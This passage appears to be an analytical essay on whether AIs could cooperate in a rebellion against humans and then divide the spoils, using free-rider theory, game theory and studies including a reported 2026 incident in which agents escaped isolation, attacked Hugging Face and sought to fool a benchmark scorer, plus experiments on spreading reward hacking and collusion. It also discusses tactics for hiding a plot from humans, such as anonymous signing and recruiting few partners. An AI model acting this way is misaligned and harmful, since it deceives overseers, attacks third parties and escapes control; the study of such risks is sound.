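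Apolte combines cascades with Tullock's argument in one model. Potential rebels weigh a reward against a punishment they suffer only if the government survives, and the punishment is twice as bad for the most reluctant of them as for the most willing. Suppose the reward is half as large as the punishment is for the most willing rebel, and the government is certain to survive if nobody rebels. If people get the reward whether or not the revolt succeeds, as with the feeling of being part of a historic moment, the revolt spreads once they expect about 71 percent of the group to join. If they get it only after a victory, they have to expect about 78 percent. AIs that cared only about the spoils would therefore have to expect somewhat more of the group to join than people who enjoy rebelling, if the rewards were the same size. Apolte thinks the spoils would probably be larger, which could cancel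 the difference.

AIs could also make their help conditional on getting help in return. This works well between two AIs, because if one stops contributing, the other can stop too, and the attempt to free-ride fails. In a large group, however, contributors can't punish free-riders by withdrawing without also hurting themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out. Two AIs that exchanged small favours for months could learn a lot about each other's reliability. But the attack itself would probably happen only once, and an AI that failed to do its part at the decisive moment could expect no punishment until the fighting was over.

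### Would AIs find it easier than people?

The free-rider problem almost disappears if the AIs are copies that want the same outcome and don't care which of them survive. A thousand such copies effectively act as one participant, whose effort raises the chance of success by the full 50 percentage points. A copy that humans shut down also loses very little, because the others keep working toward its goal. Copies that each wanted power for themselves would still face the whole free-rider problem.

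AIs with different goals might free-ride more than people do. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour selfish AIs, which pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Such AIs would be dangerous, but if they had just as little regard for each other, they would also be the most likely to leave the risk to other AIs.

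Easy communication should help the AIs act together. Olson credits Adam Smith with noticing that merchants in a town could combine to raise prices more easily than farmers scattered across the countryside could. AIs can exchange messages much faster than merchants could, though humans may monitor the channels. Talking also doesn't prove that anyone will act, and an AI that wants a rebellion has a reason to exaggerate how many others have agreed to join.

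With good communication, the AIs could divide the work so that each had a task no other AI could do. Popkin noted that this removes the temptation to free-ride, because the whole effort fails if anyone holds back. In the example with ten AIs, any one that held back would reduce the chance of success from 50 percent to zero. But the plan would also be fragile, because if each AI independently had a 90 percent chance of doing its part, all ten would do so only about 35 percent of the time.

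To reward contributors, the coalition has to know who they are, and humans could find any record of this. Sailors planning a mutiny had the same problem. Courtois and colleagues describe research by Peter Leeson showing that these sailors signed their names in a circle, so that a captain who found the paper couldn't tell who had signed first. AIs could presumably devise a digital version that revealed no names until enough of them had signed. But the sailors' method is known only from crews of about twenty, and hiding the order of the names doesn't help if humans shut down every AI on the list.

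Recruiting is dangerous even without a list. Suppose that each AI the organiser approaches has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the plot to humans. The chance that at least one has reported it is a little under 10 percent after ten approaches, and almost 100 percent after 999. An organiser would do better to approach only the few AIs whose help it needed.

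## Have AI agents helped or exploited one another in practice?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's systems jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Going by the theory of free-riding, such a large group should have struggled to mount a joint attack, since each agent would leave the risk to the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

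OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some that had impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 percent quickly joined it.

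Most of the agents wanted a way to make the automatic scorer pass them on tasks they couldn't solve. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating, and they hoped to learn more about it at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer made no such check.

### Why was there so little free-riding?

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents free-riding by working only on their own task while urging the others to look for cheats that everyone could use. Agents preferred work that would help with their own task, and a small fraction worked on little else, but most passed on what they found without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. Wijk and colleagues also note that some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they thought the scorer would fail anyone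 who did.

Much of this generosity required little sacrifice. A general cheat that worked for one agent would work for the others too, so an agent lost almost nothing by sharing it, and there was little to divide. Most agents also had a private reason to join the attack. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each could be counted under several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours.

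It is harder to explain why some agents put their own tasks at risk. Several of the group's experiments needed an agent to do something that might crash its run or make its task impossible to finish. In some of these, the run would end before anyone could use the results, so an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer, even if the risk were small.

Many volunteers had little to lose. A central coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Other volunteers had already seen the answer to their task and expected to fail whatever they did. One recruit still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance, but other agents pressed it to go ahead. It eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another recruit promised to run an experiment, tried to put it off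 by two hours, and apparently gave in when a third agent told it the result would save hundreds.

The agents may have made this small sacrifice because they cared about the group's success, which would make sense for copies with a shared aim. If an agent gave up a 2 percent chance of passing its own task to raise the chance of each of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points, the group would gain 0.3 expected passes and lose 0.02. Alternatively, the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

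Some agents backed out when the risk looked too high. One had invented a type of experiment that others went on to try, and it prepared a more ambitious version of its own. Minutes before finishing its task, it cancelled the experiment because it estimated that running it would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might have more than a 20 percent chance of ruining the agent's own result.

The incident is much better evidence about copies than about AIs with different goals. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with very similar aims. The attack's main coordinators also stopped running by early on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, so the incident doesn't show what they would have done after succeeding.

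The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, because they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They caught these agents making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, was misleading them about it. They didn't have time to check the counts of motives carefully.

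### Rules, conflicts and impersonation

The agents developed their own rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal, and some shared files had an owner, the only agent supposed to change them. In one case, an important file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It checked how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and then replaced the file. The owner later came back and thanked it.

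But nothing forced agents to follow these rules. One put a risky proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

Agents could also post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which let readers check that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

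So even copies with the same goal had trouble with shared property and false identities after a few days. AIs with different goals would have the same problems, and some would also gain from cheating their partners.

### None of the agents warned humans

An agent that informed on the others could have helped humans a great deal. The investigators' searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that tried. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

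Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. One exception was an agent that decided to stay out completely. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had suggested the email dropped the idea.

In the earlier recruiting example, each AI had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the plot. If that had been true here, the chance that none of about 1,200 agents would report it would have been roughly 6 in a million. The example was far too optimistic about how likely these agents were to report, at least where they had no obvious person to tell. However, their decisions were not independent, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. A few agents based on a model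 more inclined to report might have changed the outcome.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how one agent's misbehaviour affects others. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to cheat. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

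Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11 percent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. The rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. This looks like the kind of cascade Granovetter described, with many agents willing to cheat after seeing a single example.

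Catching cheating only partly prevented more of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat that the system had not yet judged. That number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. In another experiment, 82 percent of warned agents cheated if the system had already accepted the cheat, and 20 percent did if it hadn't.

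Vaid's experiments are good evidence that cheating can spread quickly among AI agents, but they don't test whether AIs would make sacrifices for each other. An agent that copies a cheat gets the benefit itself and gives up nothing for others, so copying is much easier than joining a rebellion. In addition, about 80 percent of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid found large differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A coalition of several companies' models would be harder to recruit if some of them reacted this way. But it is hard to predict which ones would, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

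### Coalitions inside a team

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to exploit each other. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied pairs and small groups of AI agents that could gain at their teammates' expense. Each team had to maximize its total reward by scheduling meetings, dividing up software tasks or arranging hospital transfers. In the main experiment, two members could also communicate privately. The researchers measured how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have got given the others' choices, and whether the pair fell short by less than their teammates.

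Nakamura and colleagues think most models show some tendency to collude in this setting without being prompted. But the private channel increased the pair's advantage in only 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more would go up about a third of the time. An AI judge rated the pair's conversations at least one point more collusive, on a scale from 0 to 5, in only two models. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which could have helped them without any collusion.

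When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, both measures gave a much clearer result. The pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's rating rose by at least a point, also in 15. Most models will apparently work for a coalition if someone gives them its goal, but this doesn't show that they form coalitions on their own.

Agents often planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. In the software tasks, some tried to influence their teammates by claiming authority or offering favours. This usually helped them, but in the worst cases their shortfall was more than two and a half times as large as without persuasion, because each colluder went for the task that was best for itself. AIs dividing the gains from a victory could get in each other's way for the same reason.

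In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments sometimes failed because they controlled too little. This fits Tullock's view that the danger comes from insiders in important positions. However, most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers gave the coalition members their common goal. The members had no conflicting long-term goals to reconcile.

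### Do models that reason more contribute less?

Economists study free-riding with public-goods games, in which players can keep their money or pay it into a common pool that the experimenter increases and shares equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version with four players in which contributions are doubled. Each unit returns only half a unit to the player who paid it in, so a selfish player keeps the money, as with the flood wall.

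OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), contributed in only 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, and its reasoning version in 2. The difference was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it.

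Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups that played ten rounds. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. But free-riding hurt the group as a whole. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds and could choose to join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other at their own expense. The researchers counted a player as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed a quarter of its money or less. The reasoning model o1-mini free-rode 69 percent of the time, while the four non-reasoning models never did. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode 7 percent of the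 time on its low reasoning setting, never on medium and 30 percent of the time on high.

There is only weak evidence that more capable AIs are generally worse at cooperating, which would be a serious problem for a coalition of very capable AIs. That evidence comes from old models, and the far more capable agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at length and still shared their discoveries freely.

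In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut found almost no correlation between capability and cooperation across eight models, even when a model lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model needed information from each other to complete tasks, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of what was possible, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. When software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, so it was able to do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent. Its main failing was that it withheld or delayed information.

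A small bonus for sharing information improved the results of models that had failed to cooperate, as Olson's theory of selective incentives would suggest. An AI coalition might therefore be able to fix a lack of cooperation with small rewards, provided it had something to give its members before it won.

### What happens when different models play together?

A rebellion probably needs a certain amount of total effort to succeed, and a near miss could be as bad for the rebels as a complete failure. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game with this kind of threshold. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all their savings with a probability the players know in advance.

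Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent and everyone else contributes exactly their share. A player who also contributes 20 units keeps the other 20. A player who contributes nothing makes the group miss the target and has only a 10 percent chance of keeping all 40, which averages 4 units, so a selfish player should contribute. If the risk is 10 percent, a player who contributes nothing keeps 36 units on average, so a selfish player should refuse to contribute.

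Four of the five models paid about their equal share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk. The payments look more like habit than calculation. Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. With no risk, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 0.3 units, down from about 21, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 1.4, down from 20. At a risk of 90 percent, both still paid about 20. The selfish instructions did not make these two models free-ride when failure would probably have lost them everything.

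Groups that mixed two models were less reliable. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When the Chinese model Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round, even when the group was one round of payments short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which paid slightly more than necessary, coped better with Qwen as a member. An AI coalition that needed every member's help could fail in the same way, and it might have to plan for more help than it needed.

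Some models also exploited generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 units, but only 10.5 when it played with five copies of xAI's Grok 4.20, which gave much more than their share. The free-riding did no harm in this case because the Grok players could reach the target without help.

Results from such games can depend on trivial details. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models through several economic games and found that swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. So the exact rate of free-riding in any one experiment is probably a poor guide to what AIs would do with real stakes.

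Of the experiments described here, the mixed groups come closest to a coalition of AIs with different goals, because the partners behaved differently and could gain at each other's expense. But their goals differed less than their behavior did, since every player received the same kind of payoff and reaching the target protected them all in the same way. Players also had no reason to care what their partners would do with their money after the game. An AI with its own plans for the world would have to care a great deal about what its partners did with their share of the power.

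## Can captured resources be divided so that no group breaks away?

Suppose three equally strong AIs have defeated humans and agreed to take a third of everything each. Any two of them could now overpower the other, seize its share and have half each. Cooperative game theory has a standard way to test whether any other division would be safe from such an attack.

It starts with what each group of players could get for itself, whatever everyone else did. Call this amount $v(S)$ for a group $S$, and let the spoils add up to 1. Here, $v(S)$ is 1 for any group of two or three AIs and 0 for an AI on its own. If $x_i$ is the share that goes to AI $i$, a division is in the core when the shares add up to 1 and

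$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \quad \text{for every group } S$$

If some group got less than it could secure, it could break away and give all its members more.

### Why the core is often empty

For three equal AIs, the core requires that each pair gets everything:

$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 1, \qquad x_1 + x_3 \ge 1, \qquad x_2 + x_3 \ge 1$$

Each AI belongs to two of the pairs, so adding the three conditions gives $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) \ge 3$. The shares would have to add up to at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. No division meets all three conditions, so the core is empty.

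Any deal can be broken by a better offer. If AI 1 and AI 2 split everything evenly, AI 3 gets nothing, so it can offer AI 2 a share of 0.6 to change sides. That would leave AI 1 with nothing, so it could offer AI 3 half instead of 0.4, and the bidding could go on forever.

Adding more AIs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are $n$ equal AIs and any $q$ of them can overpower the rest, where $q$ is more than half of $n$. In a core division, each group of $q$ would have to own everything, which leaves nothing for the AIs outside it. But if $q$ is less than $n$, every AI is outside some group of $q$, so every AI would have to get nothing, which is impossible if the shares add up to 1. With ten AIs, for example, the core is empty even if it takes nine to overpower the tenth.

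The exception is $q = n$, where no group can expel anyone. This might happen if each AI had a weapon powerful enough to deter all the others together. Every division is then in the core, including very unequal ones.

A general test for an empty core is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley discovered independently in the 1960s. Imagine that each AI has one unit of time to divide among the groups it belongs to, and that a group working for half the time produces half of what it can secure. The core is non-empty exactly when no timetable of this kind produces more than all the AIs could by working together the whole time. In symbols, the condition is

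$$\sum_S \lambda_S \, v(S) \le v(N)$$

for all weights $\lambda_S \ge 0$ such that the weights of the groups containing any given AI add up to 1. Here, $N$ is the group of all the AIs, and $\lambda_S$ is the time that group $S$ spends working.

Three AIs fail the test if each pair works for half the time, because the three pairs together produce $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$. In general, $n$ AIs have $n$ units of time between them and need $q$ units to produce 1, so they can produce $n/q$. This is more than 1 unless $q = n$.

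### An indispensable member

The core is not empty if one AI belongs to every group that can win. Suppose AI 2 and AI 3 can't beat AI 1 together, but AI 1 needs one of them to help it beat the other. AI 1 and AI 3 can take everything without AI 2, so AI 2 must get nothing in a core division. The same reasoning applies to AI 3, so the only division in the core gives everything to AI 1, which can always replace either partner with the other.

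This is stable but very bad for the partners. They might do better if the spoils arrive gradually, as energy or computing time would. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) considers players who divide a new dollar each period and always need one particular player's consent. If the players care enough about the future, they can sustain divisions that give the others a substantial share. But if the indispensable player can make secret side payments to each of the others, it gets the whole dollar every period. AIs that want a fair division would have good reason to watch each other's private deals.

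An AI may also be indispensable only for a while. One that runs the humans' weapons might be essential to the victory but easy to replace a month later, once its partners have built their own weapons. After that, whether a division of the spoils is in the core depends on who can overpower whom.

### How destructive would a fight have to be?

So far, the attackers have seized everything intact. Suppose instead that fighting destroys a fraction $c$ of the spoils. If the AIs have equal shares, each has $1/n$. A group of $q$ that breaks away and wins gets $(1-c)/q$ for each member, so it gains only if

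$$\frac{1-c}{q} > \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c < 1 - \frac{q}{n}$$

Suppose three AIs hold equal shares of the spoils and any two can defeat the third. Two of them gain by attacking the third only if the fight destroys less than one third of the spoils. If it destroyed 20 percent, each attacker would end up with 40 percent of the original total, up from about 33 percent. If it destroyed 40 percent, each would end up with only 30 percent and would do better not to attack.

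Suppose ten AIs each hold 0.1 of the spoils, and any six can overpower the rest. Six would gain by attacking only if the fight destroyed less than 40 percent of the spoils. They would end up with about 0.117 each if it destroyed 30 percent, and about 0.083 if it destroyed half. If it took nine AIs to overpower the tenth, a loss of just over 10 percent would deter them, because they would be seizing only one more share to divide among themselves.

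Equal shares are the hardest division to upset in this model. If three AIs have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two poorer ones together hold half of the spoils, so they gain from any fight that destroys less than half. When $c$ is below $1 - q/n$, some group can gain by breaking away under every division. At or above that level, the equal division is in the core, meaning that no group can gain by breaking away from it.

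Game theorists use a similar idea to measure how far a game is from having a stable division. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) mentions the least core as one of several substitutes for an empty core. It consists of the divisions that would be safe if breaking away carried the lowest penalty that makes any division safe. For equal AIs that seize everything intact, this penalty is exactly $1 - q/n$. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) computes it for large numbers of random games in which players have different weights and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. For a fixed quota, games with more varied weights were less stable on average. So unequal strength doesn't necessarily make a division safer, although having an indispensable member does.

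The risk of losing can deter an attack, just as destruction can. Suppose two of the three AIs have a 75 percent chance of beating the other, and would get nothing if they lost. If fighting also destroyed 20 percent of the spoils, attacking would be worth $0.75 \times 0.8 / 2 = 0.3$ to each of them, less than the one-third share each already has. Neither the risk nor the destruction alone would deter them.

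A war between advanced AIs might destroy most of what is on Earth. But an ambitious AI may care mainly about the resources in space, which such a war would hardly touch, and $c$ could then be close to zero. The risk of being destroyed would have to do nearly all the deterring. (The formula doesn't cover AIs with modest wants, which would have much less reason to attack.)

### Does an empty core lead to a fight?

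If the core is empty, then under every division some group could do better by breaking away, but it won't necessarily do so. In the earlier example, AI 3 offered AI 2 a share of 0.6 to abandon its even split with AI 1. AI 2 may well decide to keep its half, because it can see that if it accepted, AI 1 would make AI 3 a better offer, which could leave AI 2 with nothing.

The stable set, a concept from game theory's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, captures some of this. It is a set of divisions in which none can be upset in favour of another in the set, and every division outside the set can be upset in favour of one inside. For three players of whom any two can win, the three divisions that give half each to two players and nothing to the other form a stable set. Moving from one of these divisions to another helps one player and hurts one, so no majority supports it. Under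 any other division, at least two players have less than half, and they can team up to get half each.

The theory doesn't determine which two players will benefit. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) points out that the game also has infinitely many other stable sets. In each of these, one player's share is fixed and the other two can divide the rest in any way. AIs might therefore settle on a division that holds because they all expect it to, but they would first have to reach the same expectation.

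If they try to agree on shares before they attack, any AI that the others leave out still has humans to turn to.

### Who gets what when AIs take turns to propose?

Parliaments face the same problem as the three AIs, because any majority could vote to give itself the whole budget, yet they still pass budgets. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) attributes this to the rules for who can make proposals and how members vote on them.

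In the simplest version of their model, the legislature picks a member at random to propose a division. If at least $q$ of the $n$ members vote for it, it takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise, the legislature picks a new proposer at random. Members value a share they get one round later at $\delta$ times its size, where $\delta$ is at most 1.

All members have the same prospects before a proposer is picked, so each expects $1/n$ on average. A member who helps to vote a proposal down can therefore expect $\delta/n$ from the next round, and will accept any offer at least that good. The proposer needs $q - 1$ votes besides its own. It offers $\delta/n$ to that many members, nothing to the rest, and keeps

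$$1 - (q-1)\frac{\delta}{n}$$

If members lose nothing by waiting, a proposer in a group of three keeps two thirds, gives one partner a third, and gives the other member nothing. In a group of ten where six votes are enough, the proposer keeps half, five partners get a tenth each, and four members get nothing. Both proposals pass immediately, even though the core is empty, meaning that under any division some group could do better by breaking away.

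Members may also have different numbers of votes. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) found that in a very similar game, a member's bargaining power is proportional to its votes. A proposer that needs two more votes can get them from one member with two votes or from two members with one each, so it won't give the larger member more than the two smaller ones together. An AI twice as strong as another might likewise expect about twice the share.

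However, members of a legislature accept the result of a vote because the state will enforce it. Four AIs that got nothing from the other six would have no such reason to accept the result. If they still controlled weapons or computing power, they could immediately start offering deals to members of the majority. The model is a reasonable guide to how the AIs would divide resources only if the losers are too weak to bargain for a new division or the AIs have some way to make the result binding.

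### When resources are also fighting strength

In all these models, an AI's strength does not depend on how much it owns. That would be unrealistic for AIs, since an AI that captures data centres and factories can use them to run more copies of itself and build more weapons. Dividing the captured resources would therefore also divide military power.

The economist James Jordan studied this situation in *Pillage and property* (2006). In his pillage games, any group can rob a less powerful group at no cost and with no risk of failure. In the most important version, a group's power is its total wealth. The players who would gain from a redistribution fight those who would lose, and anyone whose wealth would be unaffected stays out.

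*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) proves that under these rules the only completely safe divisions, which make up the core, are those where one player owns everything or two players own half each. If a player has something but less than half, the others together are richer and can rob it. If a player has more than half but not everything, it can rob everyone else.

But players who look ahead can sustain many other divisions. Jordan proved that the game has exactly one stable set, which contains every division where each share is either zero or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For example, AI 1 could hold a half, and AI 2 and AI 3 a quarter each.

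Under this division, AI 1 is twice as rich as AI 2 but can't rob it, because AI 3 would defend AI 2, and together they have half of everything, exactly as much as AI 1. If AI 3 stayed out of the fight, AI 1 could easily rob AI 2. AI 3 defends AI 2 because it foresees that AI 1 would then have three quarters of everything and could rob AI 3 next.

AI 1 could also invite AI 2 to help it rob AI 3. Together they are rich enough to do it, but AI 1 would take part only if it got some of the loot, which would give it more than half of all the resources. AI 2 refuses because it would be the next victim.

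Equal thirds, by contrast, are not stable. Two AIs can rob the third and end up with half each, and neither can then rob the other because they are equally strong. Four AIs with a quarter each are safe, since any two are only as strong as the other two. In this game, an equal division lasts only if the number of AIs is a power of two.

These results depend heavily on how wealth turns into power. In *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2003), Jordan also analysed a game where a group needs more than half of all the wealth to take anything. Any division that gives one AI exactly half, such as a half, a third and a sixth, is then stable. The same division isn't stable in the pillage game, because the AI with a third could rob the AI with a sixth while the richest AI did nothing.

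*Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) gives more examples. If an AI's power rises with the square root of its wealth, the balanced division becomes two thirds, a sixth and a sixth, because the two poorer AIs are stronger together than one AI with their combined wealth. If the larger group always wins and wealth only breaks ties, the core is empty, and the stable set for three AIs consists of even splits between two of them. For one formula that combines a group's size and wealth, Jordan found no stable set.

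Distance could also affect whether a division is stable, because AIs can't defend each other if their forces are far apart. Jung adds separate regions to Jordan's game and lets players combine their power only when they are in the same region. With four players and two regions, there is no stable set. But when players can forecast each other's moves, the stable divisions of wealth are much the same as in a single region.

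Mackenzie and colleagues constructed a game with one naturally powerful player and three weak ones that has two stable sets of divisions. In such a game, even AIs with perfect foresight might disagree about which divisions would last, and could start a fight that each side expected the other to avoid.

A small change can also upset Jordan's balance. If AI 1 invests its half a little better than the others invest their shares and reaches 51 percent of all wealth, it can beat AI 2 and AI 3 together and take everything. Fighting would have to destroy at least 49 percent of the total to make this unattractive. AIs would probably also find it hard to measure each other's strength this precisely. Pillage games are a good reason to doubt that the winners must fight, but this division may not last, because it holds only while no AI grows faster than the others.

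### How do people and language models divide a prize?

Economists have run many experiments based on Baron and Ferejohn's model, usually with small groups who divide money by majority vote. People often leave some members with nothing. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection*, participants first spent resources competing for the right to make a proposal. More than three quarters of the proposals relied on a minimum winning coalition, one that would lose if any one member left. Participants rejected fewer than 15 percent of these proposals.

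But the divisions are less lopsided than the theory implies. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, found that proposers had much less power than expected because their partners refused to accept small shares. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared votes on a fixed proposal with votes where members could suggest amendments. Amendments led to longer delays and more equal divisions, although proposers still got more than their partners. AIs without a parliament's rules could always make a counter-offer, so their bargaining might be more like the votes with amendments.

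People also behave differently if they have earned the prize. In an experiment by Merkel and Vanberg, groups earned money by scoring points in a quiz and then divided it. When everyone had to agree, all the proposals fell between an equal split and a split in proportion to points. The same was mostly true under majority rule, though Merkel and Vanberg had expected otherwise, and few participants tried to cut anyone out. AIs that had just won a war together might feel bound by similar ideas of fairness. But the quiz players were dividing small sums, and none had to worry that a partner would use its share to attack them.

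There is less evidence about AIs. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a language model each represented a different group. One copy chose a plan, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group got a fallback payoff. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played two versions of 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, under both majority rule and unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two plans passed, and both helped every group.

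In another 60 games, played with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, a plan passed only if all three representatives voted for it. In one game, the fallback if the plan failed was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer chose one that gave its own group 77 points and the second group only 33. The second representative voted no, so every group got the fallback. The proposer could have chosen a plan that gave its own group 57 points and left the other two better off than the fallback did.

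This kind of mistake was common. In all 60 games, the representative that stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only 6. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so in 31, about as many as if it had chosen at random. The voters did much better. Across both versions of the 60 games, they approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the representative whose group would lose points vetoed each of the other 83.

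Both models date from 2025. More capable AIs would probably miss fewer deals that suit everyone when a deal needs every vote. But if a majority is enough, being better at counting votes gives a proposer no reason to include the third party.

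## Would the winners keep expelling partners?

A majority that expels one partner, meaning it destroys or disarms that partner and takes its share, can go on to expel another. If six of ten equally strong AIs expel the other four, any four of the six can then expel the remaining two. The expulsions might continue until one AI controls everything, or they might stop early because an AI that would be expelled next refuses to help expel the others.

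### Riker's size principle

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winners don't share with more partners than they need. According to his size principle, only minimum winning coalitions form, provided that four conditions hold: the contest is zero-sum, the players can make side payments, they are rational, and they have perfect information. By "rational", Riker meant that players want to win. With perfect information, they know exactly how much support is enough.

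Under these conditions a coalition of everyone is worthless, because there is nobody left to take from. Riker applied this to total war. He expected the winners to start squabbling, because victory removes the losers and leaves a coalition of everyone who matters. Davis quotes this argument in *Victims of Success?* but doubts that history supports it. An AI coalition would reach this point once humans had lost and the AIs could gain more only at each other's expense.

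Riker's critics and defenders argued over an example with five players. If three of them unite, they take 30 from the other two and get 10 each. If four unite, they take 20 from the fifth and get 5 each. If all five unite, they get nothing. Three members of a group of four could therefore double their gains by expelling the fourth, who would go from gaining 5 to losing 15.

The political scientist Robert Butterworth objected that the fourth player would compensate its partners for keeping it. It could give them 6 each, which would leave each with 11, more than they would get by expelling it. The fourth player would then lose 13, instead of the 15 it would lose if expelled. Riker replied that this amounts to three players winning 33, when the rules allow three players only 30.

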